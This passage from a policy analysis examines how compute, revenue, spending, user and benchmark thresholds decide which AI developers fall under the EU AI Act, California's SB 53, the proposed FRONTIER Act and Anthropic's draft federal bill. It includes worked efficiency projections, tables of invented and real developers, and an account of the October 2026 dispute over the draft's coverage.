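Even if the forecast of 235 models is right, the number of regulated companies would be smaller. About a dozen developers made the 33 models in the mid-2025 count. A duty to publish a safety framework applies once per company, so the regulator's work on frameworks would grow more slowly than its work on model reports.

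### Less compute for the same ability

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ *g*^*t*

Nobody knows *g* precisely. Epoch AI cites estimates from 1.8 to 5.3. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, uses a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year. Other estimates are about 3 and about 6, and some estimates for developers catching up with a rival range from 16 to 60. The table shows how much compute would be needed to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today.

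| Gain per year | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (doubling every 16 months) | 5.9 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, then in three years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using less than 4 percent of the compute. The new model would be well below both the European and American thresholds.

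Estimates of progress differ partly because researchers hold different things constant. Measuring the compute needed to reach a given loss in pre-training misses most of the gains from later reinforcement learning. Test scores include those gains, so they usually show faster progress, but they can exaggerate it if developers train on material that resembles the tests.

Catch-up estimates instead measure how much compute a follower needs to match what a leader has already done. The follower can copy published methods, skip the leader's failed experiments and perhaps distil the leader's model. If Epoch's estimates are right, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5 about eight months later with roughly a seventh of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed falls about 18-fold a year.

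But the estimated rate depends heavily on which two models are compared. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored Grok 4 six months after Grok 4's release, using about one eighty-sixth of the compute. That implies that the compute needed to reach a given score falls more than 7,000-fold a year. Most of that gap probably reflects Grok 4's inefficiency. Transformer reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not judged markedly better than smaller rivals.

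The catch-up rates also become implausible when compounded. If the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations after three years, using less than one six-hundredth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. These rates are better evidence of how soon a rival will reproduce a new ability than of how little compute the ability will eventually need, but the first reproduction may be what matters for a law about dangerous models.

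Researchers combine hardware and efficiency gains in a measure called effective compute, the amount of compute that would have been needed in a base year to get the same result:

effective compute = training compute × *g*^(years since the base year)

With a threefold gain a year, a run of 10^26 operations in 2030 would match the effective compute of a 2025 run of 2.4 × 10^28, nearly 50 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Many of the 235 models in the forecast could therefore be far behind the leaders of 2030 and still be more capable than anything available in 2025. Covering them all would strain a small regulator, but the threshold would not necessarily be too broad, because those models might be dangerous.

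Whether lawmakers should raise or lower a compute threshold over time depends on which models the law is meant to cover. Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and training efficiency improves threefold a year. Within three years, lawmakers would have to raise a threshold of 10^26 operations to about 1.3 × 10^28 to keep covering only the leaders, or lower it to about 3.7 × 10^24 to keep covering every model with the abilities of one trained with 10^26 operations today. These two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so no single compute threshold can serve both purposes.

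Writing the threshold in effective compute would suit the second purpose, but someone would have to choose the rate *g*. Using one official rate for the whole industry is the same as lowering the ordinary threshold on a schedule, and after three years the thresholds based on the 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold estimates differ by a factor of 26. Giving each developer its own rate would be more accurate, but the rate depends on secret methods, and the developer would have an incentive to understate it.

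### How the other metrics age

Inflation slowly lowers the real value of a fixed revenue threshold. California's SB 53 does not index its $500 million figure, which at 3 percent inflation would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years. Growth in the AI industry pushes companies past the threshold much faster. Anthropic went from below the threshold to about nine times the threshold in one year, and a company with $100 million in revenue that doubles every year would pass it in a little over two years.

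This kind of aging does limited harm. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford a safety framework even if twenty others earn as much. The threshold identifies the industry's leaders less well, but it can still exempt firms that cannot afford to comply.

Budgets at the leading AI companies are growing quickly, even if the companies themselves change slowly. A research spending threshold may therefore go out of date sooner than Ball and Ramakrishnan expect, since they assume that both change slowly. Epoch AI estimates that spending on the largest training cluster has historically grown about threefold a year. Its *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of that year will need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars if current trends continue. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research would then be a minor one.

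A fixed sum also buys more capability each year. Epoch AI expects computing power per dollar to grow 1.3-fold a year. If efficiency also tripled each year, the price of a given capability would fall 3.9-fold a year, or 59-fold over three years. A run that costs $139 million today would then cost about $2.4 million. Dangerous models therefore fall below spending thresholds even sooner than they fall below compute thresholds. Spending thresholds still remain a good test of whether a company can pay for compliance.

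User thresholds go out of date more slowly, at least for harms that depend on how many people use a service. The EU's threshold of 45 million users, about a tenth of its population, changes with the population, and a service used by a tenth of Europeans can mislead as many people in 2030 as it can now. More AI services will exceed the threshold as adoption spreads, but only because more of them will have that many users.

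A threshold based on user count goes out of date when each person starts using the model much more. Epoch AI estimates that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled roughly every month, while the number of researchers has not. One person who directs a hundred agents still counts as one user, though the agents could break into far more computers than a person typing questions could.

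Capability scores avoid the efficiency problem, but the tests go out of date. The best model scored about 5 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, when the set launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, QbitAI reported in September 2026. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

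The two scores come from different problem sets because Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. This was part of an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Some early models may have lost marks on faulty questions, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. But corrections alone are unlikely to explain a jump from one problem in twenty to nearly all of them.

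If a legislature had set a threshold of 50 percent on this test in July 2025, the law would have covered no model at the time. Fourteen months later it would have covered the leading model, but the test could not have supported a higher tier for more capable ones. The change of problem set would also have raised a legal question, because a statute that named the original test would have tied developers' duties to questions that the test's makers had found to be wrong.

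Epoch AI can add harder tests to its Capabilities Index as old ones saturate, but a threshold set at a fixed score still eventually covers models that no longer lead. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and by September 2026 the top three models scored 166, 164 and 162, according to Epoch AI.

A threshold of 150 would also have separated competing models with nearly equal scores almost at random. In Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5.1 scored 150.25 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.93, but the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 146.6 to 152.6. Older scores can also shift slightly as new tests and models enter the index, so a law would have to specify which edition of the index applies.

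A fixed pass mark is better suited to a test for one dangerous ability. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen does not become safer when ten other models can do the same. Lawmakers would need to change the mark only if defences improved or if the test stopped measuring the ability. They would still have to replace questions that leaked into training data.

### Who may change a threshold

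*Article 51* of the EU AI Act (2024) requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of what might justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower it, because smaller runs become more capable. More efficient hardware is usually a reason to raise it, because more companies can afford large runs. The article does not specify which reason should take priority.

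In practice, the pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold while also letting developers rebut the presumption of risk.

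The Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which let it regulate models below the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 operations in the following months. The threshold was still the same in early December.

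California considered letting officials change by regulation which models or developers are covered, but decided against it. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Later amendments replaced that power with the Department of Technology's annual report, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

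The California Department of Technology can only recommend changes, so any change needs a new statute. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027, and the entry in California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed as of August 2026. The department has said it may publish the comments it received, with the senders' names.

If the legislature acted on that first report in 2027 and the change took effect the following January, as SB 53 did, the new definition would apply from January 2028, two years after the original. If efficiency tripled each year, a developer could by then match a model trained with 10^26 operations in January 2026 using only about 1.1 × 10^25.

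Reason Foundation doubts that the department can persuade the legislature year after year. It also warns that states' definitions could diverge as each sets its own. If California changed its definition, it would stop matching New York's and Illinois's until those states made the same change.

The instructions for the review also favour raising the threshold over lowering it. They aim to cover models "at the frontier", so as the largest training runs grow, there is a reason to raise the figure. A smaller model that had become dangerous through better methods would be hard to describe as at the frontier, even though the law's purpose is to prevent catastrophe.

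The proposed FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, after public notice and comment, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The summary describes no power to lower them, so that would presumably take another act of Congress.

One reason for this asymmetry is that lowering a threshold places duties on companies that had none, and many people think only an elected legislature should do that. But raising a threshold removes protection from the public, which is also a serious decision, and the bill would leave it to an official. The ban on lowering the threshold also makes it harder for the official to follow the instructions to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If someone built a dangerous model with 2 × 10^25 operations, the official would know that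 the threshold was too high but could not lower it.

One compromise would let an agency raise or lower a threshold within limits set by statute, for example by no more than a factor of three a year, and require a vote of the legislature for larger changes. Anthropic proposes that an agency review its thresholds every year. That interval is about right because, at mid-range estimates of efficiency gains, a threshold that was correct in January would be too high by a factor of three to six by December.

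Whoever lowers a threshold must decide what happens to existing models. By Epoch's count, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 in mid-2025 would have raised the number of models above it from two to 33. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so without a transitional rule, a company that trained a model above the new threshold years ago could come under the law as soon as the change took effect.

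### Thresholds relative to the largest run

A law could avoid repeated amendments by tying the threshold to the largest training run to date. It might cover any model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 operations, and it would rise automatically when a larger model was trained.

This would keep the number of covered models manageable. Epoch AI uses the same one-tenth cutoff to describe models near the frontier, and finds that about three models a year have historically met it. In its median scenario, 11 of the 162 notable models released in 2030 meet the cutoff. Its aggressive scenario has 56 such models.

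The first difficulty is that a developer would not know the threshold when it planned its training run. Suppose the threshold is 5 × 10^25 and a developer starts a run of 8 × 10^25. It hires testers and begins a safety framework. Two months later a rival reveals a run of 10^27, the threshold doubles to 10^26, and the developer is no longer covered. Because the record can only rise, a change in the threshold can exempt a run but never bring one under the obligations, provided that everyone knows the record.

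A threshold tied to the compute of leading models would be hard to predict at present, because the leading companies keep their compute secret and a correction like Epoch's sixfold revision for GPT-4.5 could raise or lower the threshold. A rule based on rank would be even harder to predict. If a law covered the five largest models released each year, a developer with a training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP might rank fourth and be covered or ninth and not be, and could not be sure which until December.

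A regulator could restore certainty by collecting compute totals in confidence and announcing one threshold a year that applies only to runs beginning at least six months later. It would have to round the figure, because anyone who knew that the threshold was exactly a tenth of the largest run could multiply by ten and learn a rival's confidential total. A relative threshold would probably need an arrangement like this to meet California's preference for early determinations.

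A relative threshold also exempts models because their rivals have grown, and no choice of dates would fix that. If the threshold is a tenth of the record and the record rises fivefold a year, a model that sets the record falls below the threshold in about 17 months. A similar model trained after that would be exempt, although it could do as much harm as the first. Efficiency gains make the problem worse, because the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls while the threshold rises. A relative threshold suits duties meant for whoever is furthest ahead, such as early warning of abilities not seen before, but it needs a separate capability test to catch the models that follow.

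## Combining metrics: which developers each rule catches

Most of the laws and bills use more than one metric, because each metric alone misses developers that another would catch. A law can cover only developers that meet both tests ("and") or any developer that meets at least one ("or"). This choice can matter more than the thresholds. An "and" rule can exempt a laboratory with billions of dollars to spend if it meets only one test.

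### "And" and "or"

The table describes ten invented developers. Five have a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

| Developer | Training compute (10^25 FLOP) | Annual revenue | Annual AI research spending | Dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | 40 | $9 billion | $12 billion | Yes |
| Cloud company | 20 | $80 billion | $15 billion | Yes |
| Laboratory with no product | 15 | None | $2 billion | Yes |
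| App maker with an efficient model | 4 | $1.2 billion | $400 million | Yes |
| Start-up that distils other models | 0.2 | $20 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Start-up with poor training data | 12 | $90 million | $250 million | No |
| Telephone company | 11 | $15 billion | $300 million | No |
| Supermarket chain | 3 | $20 billion | $100 million | No |
| Translation firm | 0.5 | $30 million | $10 million | No |
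| University | 0.1 | None | $5 million | No |

The next table applies five rules to these developers, with thresholds of 10^26 operations for compute, $500 million a year for revenue and $1 billion a year for research spending.

| Rule | Dangerous developers covered (of 5) | Harmless developers covered (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3 | 2 |
| Revenue | 3 | 2 |
| Compute and revenue | 2 | 1 |
| Compute or revenue | 4 | 3 |
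| Compute, and either revenue or spending | 3 | 1 |

A rule that requires developers to meet both the compute and revenue thresholds exempts the start-up with poor data and the supermarket chain, but it also exempts the laboratory and the app maker. A rule that requires only one of them covers all four. The last rule in the table does best here, because it covers as many dangerous developers as compute alone and one fewer harmless developer. It would do worse if the start-up with poor data had built a dangerous model. No rule in the table covers the start-up that distils, because it is small by every measure except what its model can do.

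Other examples would give other counts, but "and" can never cover a developer that either test alone would leave out, and "or" can never exempt one that either test alone would cover. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose each test catches a share *p* of dangerous developers:

share caught with "and" = *p* × *p*

share caught with "or" = 1 − (1 − *p*)²

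If *p* is 80 percent, "and" catches 64 percent and "or" catches 96 percent. By the same formulas, if each test wrongly covers 10 percent of harmless developers, "and" covers 1 percent of them and "or" covers 19 percent. With 10 dangerous developers and 1,000 harmless ones, switching from "and" to "or" would catch about three more dangerous developers and burden 180 more harmless ones. That explains why legislators who worry about start-ups tend to choose "and".

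Compute and revenue are correlated because large companies can afford large training runs. The more often two tests agree, the less it matters whether a law requires developers to meet both or just one. The cost test in California's SB 1047 is an extreme case because, according to the bill's sponsors, every model above the compute threshold also met the cost test.

In its comments on the California working group's draft report, the Institute for Law & AI agreed that thresholds based on a model's compute, combined with other metrics, are for now preferable to thresholds based on the developer alone. It also expected any numerical threshold to go out of date, and wanted definitions that officials could update quickly and easily.

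In the code section that Counsel Stack reproduces, SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that also meets a second test. The law therefore joins its tests with "and", but only for the heavier duties. It would place some duties on five of the ten invented developers, and the heavier duties on three of those five. Tiers like these make the choice between the two errors less stark, because a developer that meets only the first test still has the duties attached to it.

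### The European presumption and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it passes a compute threshold, but officials can exempt models above the threshold and add models below it. A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the European Commission that its model has passed the threshold. It must substantiate its argument that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

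The power to designate models below the threshold corrects the opposite error. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must take into account:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing used for training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and which tools it can use
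- the model's impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but not until at least six months have passed.

The Act covers a model if it passes the compute test and the provider fails to rebut the presumption, or if the Commission designates it. At the European threshold, compute alone would cover seven of the ten invented developers, four of them dangerous. The three harmless ones could contest the presumption, and the Commission could bring in the start-up that distils by designating its model. With perfect information, the Commission could sort all ten correctly, but in practice it would have to notice a start-up that had spent $30 million on research and had few customers.

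It is unclear whether the Commission has yet accepted a provider's rebuttal or designated a model below the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which should eventually show any designations. A successful rebuttal would be harder for outsiders to see because it would keep the model off the list.

### Nine developers under four rules

*Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares frontier AI rules, finds signs of a consensus that developers should publish and implement safety frameworks. The laws differ more on which developers should do so.

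Applying the rules to real companies requires figures that many of them keep secret. The Next Web judged in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that Anthropic's proposal would cover Anthropic itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. The table below combines that list with company figures and Epoch AI's compute estimates. "Known" means the company's own figures settle the answer, "estimated" means the answer depends on outside estimates or reporting, and "unknown" means public figures do not settle it. The table covers only the numerical tests, not whether an American state could enforce its law against a company in China.

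| Developer | EU compute threshold | SB 53, heavier duties | FRONTIER Act bill, large tier | Anthropic's proposal | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, estimated | Yes, estimated | Yes, estimated | Yes, estimated | Epoch AI: GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP; about $5 billion spent on research computing in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Yes, estimated | Yes, estimated | Yes, estimated | Yes, estimated | Epoch AI: Claude Opus 4 above 10^26 FLOP, speculative; IPO filing: $4.59 billion in revenue in 2025 |
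| Google | Yes, estimated | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, estimated | The Next Web; no compute estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Meta | Yes, known | Unknown | Unknown | Probably, estimated | Meta: Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP; The Next Web |
| xAI | Yes, estimated | Probably, estimated | Yes, estimated | Yes, estimated | Epoch AI: Grok 4 at 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP; The Next Web |
| DeepSeek | No, estimated | No, estimated | No, estimated | No, estimated | Epoch AI: V4 Pro at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
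| Mistral | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Compute, AI revenue and research spending not established |
| Xiaomi | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Sales far above $500 million; compute not established |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | No, estimated | No, estimated | Unknown | No known product; compute and spending undisclosed |

Google and Meta both have far more revenue than any of the rules require, so the only uncertainty is how much compute they have used. Judging from their budgets, both have probably passed the American threshold of 10^26 operations, since they could easily afford a run of that size.

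xAI's revenue is the less certain part of its result under SB 53. The company merged with the social network X in 2025, and the law counts gross revenue from every source, including advertising. Its spending is easier to infer. At $2 a chip-hour, Grok 4's training run alone would have cost almost $700 million. Adding experiments, staff and other models over three years would very likely bring the total above the $1 billion in the FRONTIER Act bill. The bill also counts money spent on chips in full, regardless of how the company spreads the cost in its accounts, according to the U.S. House of Representatives text.

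Anthropic is also close to a boundary that the table doesn't show. Its revenue for 2024 and 2025 adds up to $4.98 billion, just short of the $5 billion over 36 months that the bill requires for its top tier. Sales in the first weeks of 2026 would have taken the company past that figure, but if the bill had been in force, it would also have needed $10 billion in AI spending to enter the tier.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro falls below the European threshold by about 3 percent, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in an outside estimate. If the true figure were 1.05 × 10^25, the Act would presume that the model posed systemic risk. V4 Pro is an obvious candidate for designation either way, since it performed about as well as GPT-5 in American government tests. DeepSeek is the only company in the table that would clearly gain from a compute threshold, because its methods are efficient enough to keep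 a strong model below it.

Xiaomi resembles the retailer in the earlier examples. It would pass SB 53's revenue test on handset sales alone, so its status depends on whether it has trained a model with 10^26 operations. Under Anthropic's proposal, handset sales would not count.

Every "yes" in the SB 53 column depends on an Epoch AI estimate of compute. California's officials can ask developers for better figures, but the public cannot use the statute's test to tell which developers it covers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer and colleagues, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. One of its advisers, Dean Ball, co-wrote the case for a spending threshold and now works at OpenAI. Another contributor has since joined Anthropic, which, like OpenAI,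 has a direct interest in where California draws the line.

### Has any model passed 10^26 operations?

The claim that no model has reached the American threshold was reasonable in mid-2024, but by Epoch AI's later estimates, xAI's Grok 3 (3.5 × 10^26 operations) and Grok 4 (5.0 × 10^26) both exceeded it.

These figures could be wrong. Dividing both by 2.2, the average error when Epoch AI infers compute from test scores, gives 1.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3 and 2.3 × 10^26 for Grok 4, still above the 10^26 threshold. It would take an unusually large overestimate, such as one matching the sixfold revision to GPT-4.5, to put both models below it. SB 53 therefore very likely applied to at least one developer when it took effect.

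### The rich laboratory without sales

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the laboratory Safe Superintelligence. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, says the company was valued at $32 billion and has about 320 words on its website. The post uses the name "Ilya loophole" for a rule that lets a well-funded laboratory train frontier models without any obligations because it has no revenue.

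The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which even an ordinary "frontier developer" also had to meet a revenue test, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. This loophole would have exempted a laboratory without revenue from the draft's frontier duties, whatever models it trained.

In its post, the Canary Institute praises the FRONTIER Act for fixing this. The Act does so at the lowest tier, where every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Institute also says the new spending test catches laboratories with modest revenue and enormous budgets at the higher tiers, but this is true only if "modest" means more than $50 million over three years. A laboratory that has spent $5 billion and earned $40 million stays in the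 lowest tier, because the higher tiers cover only developers that meet both the spending and revenue tests.

The same laboratory would meet the size test in Anthropic's proposal if it spent more than $1 billion of that money in a year, because either revenue or spending is enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, a laboratory in the lowest tier would avoid the safety framework and yearly audit, stay off the public register of developers, and not have to tell the government who owns it. If it never released a model, it would not have to produce a transparency report either. Large developers, by contrast, must report catastrophic risks even from models they use only in-house, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

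Replacing "both" with "either" in the bill would close the gap, but the large tier would then include every frontier developer that had earned more than $50 million in three years, even a small company with one successful product. Deleting the revenue condition would be better, because that condition mainly protects laboratories that do not need protecting. The Canary Institute suggests a narrower change, extending the register to the lowest tier. The public would then know that the laboratory existed, but not how it managed its risks.

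### The October dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft federal bill. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

David Sacks objected to the draft's coverage the next day. He wrote on X that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes this as a dispute over the compute threshold of 10^25 operations.

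A compute threshold of 10^25 operations is low. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, the cost of a run that size will fall from about $14 million to about $6 million in three years. Used alone, this threshold would soon cover many start-ups.

But the June framework also requires a developer to pass a revenue or spending test. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the same scope but attributes it to the framework, not to the text of the draft. If the draft keeps this size test, as Anthropic's description of the draft suggests, a start-up that spends $14 million on a training run would remain exempt unless it was also large enough to pass the test.

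Sacks's objection is harder to dismiss in the long run. As computing gets cheaper, nearly every company that trains a general-purpose model will pass 10^25 operations, and only the size test will limit which of them the law covers. A successful software company could then come under the law because customers paid $500 million a year for its AI features, even if its models were years behind the leaders. Anthropic's proposal to adjust the revenue figure for inflation would slow this only slightly in a fast-growing industry. The yearly review that the framework recommends might not help either. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found almost no rulemaking power in the leaked draft, so officials might be unable to raise the thresholds themselves.

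Sacks is therefore right that the rule would cover more companies over time, but "most of Silicon Valley" is a large exaggeration if the size test remains. Most of the added companies would be established businesses with the money to comply.

There is also a safety argument for a lower compute threshold. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it called 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point but warned that it might not cover some powerful models. Lowering the figure to 10^25 while keeping a size test would catch more of the efficient models from large developers, but would still miss those from small ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro would still fall just below the 10^25 threshold.

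In August, before the draft became public, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it favoured exempted firms below a revenue or spending threshold (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes the post). His post answers the general charge that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups, but not the prediction that the number of covered companies would grow.

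In October, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave the closest thing to an official reply. His statement, reprinted in the newsletter thezvi, addressed four criticisms, none of them about the compute threshold. One concerned "risk thresholds", by which he meant how much harm a model must threaten before a court could block it. The others concerned the override of state laws, the power to block models, and whether the proposal took enough account of the summer's security incidents.

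Those were the main complaints from people who wanted a stronger bill. In reactions collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some key ways. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Ball's co-author on company-based regulation, called it "astonishingly bad". Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. None of these critics objected that the bill would cover too many companies.

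The override of state laws could reduce coverage of smaller developers. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, earns $40 million a year and spends $300 million on research. It has SB 53's lighter duties but would not meet the size test in Anthropic's June framework. Baker Botts reports that the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If the override applied to developers that the federal law left out, this start-up would have fewer duties than it has now, the reverse of what Sacks predicted. Cimino said Anthropic planned to revise the draft's language on state laws, so its effect on such companies could change.
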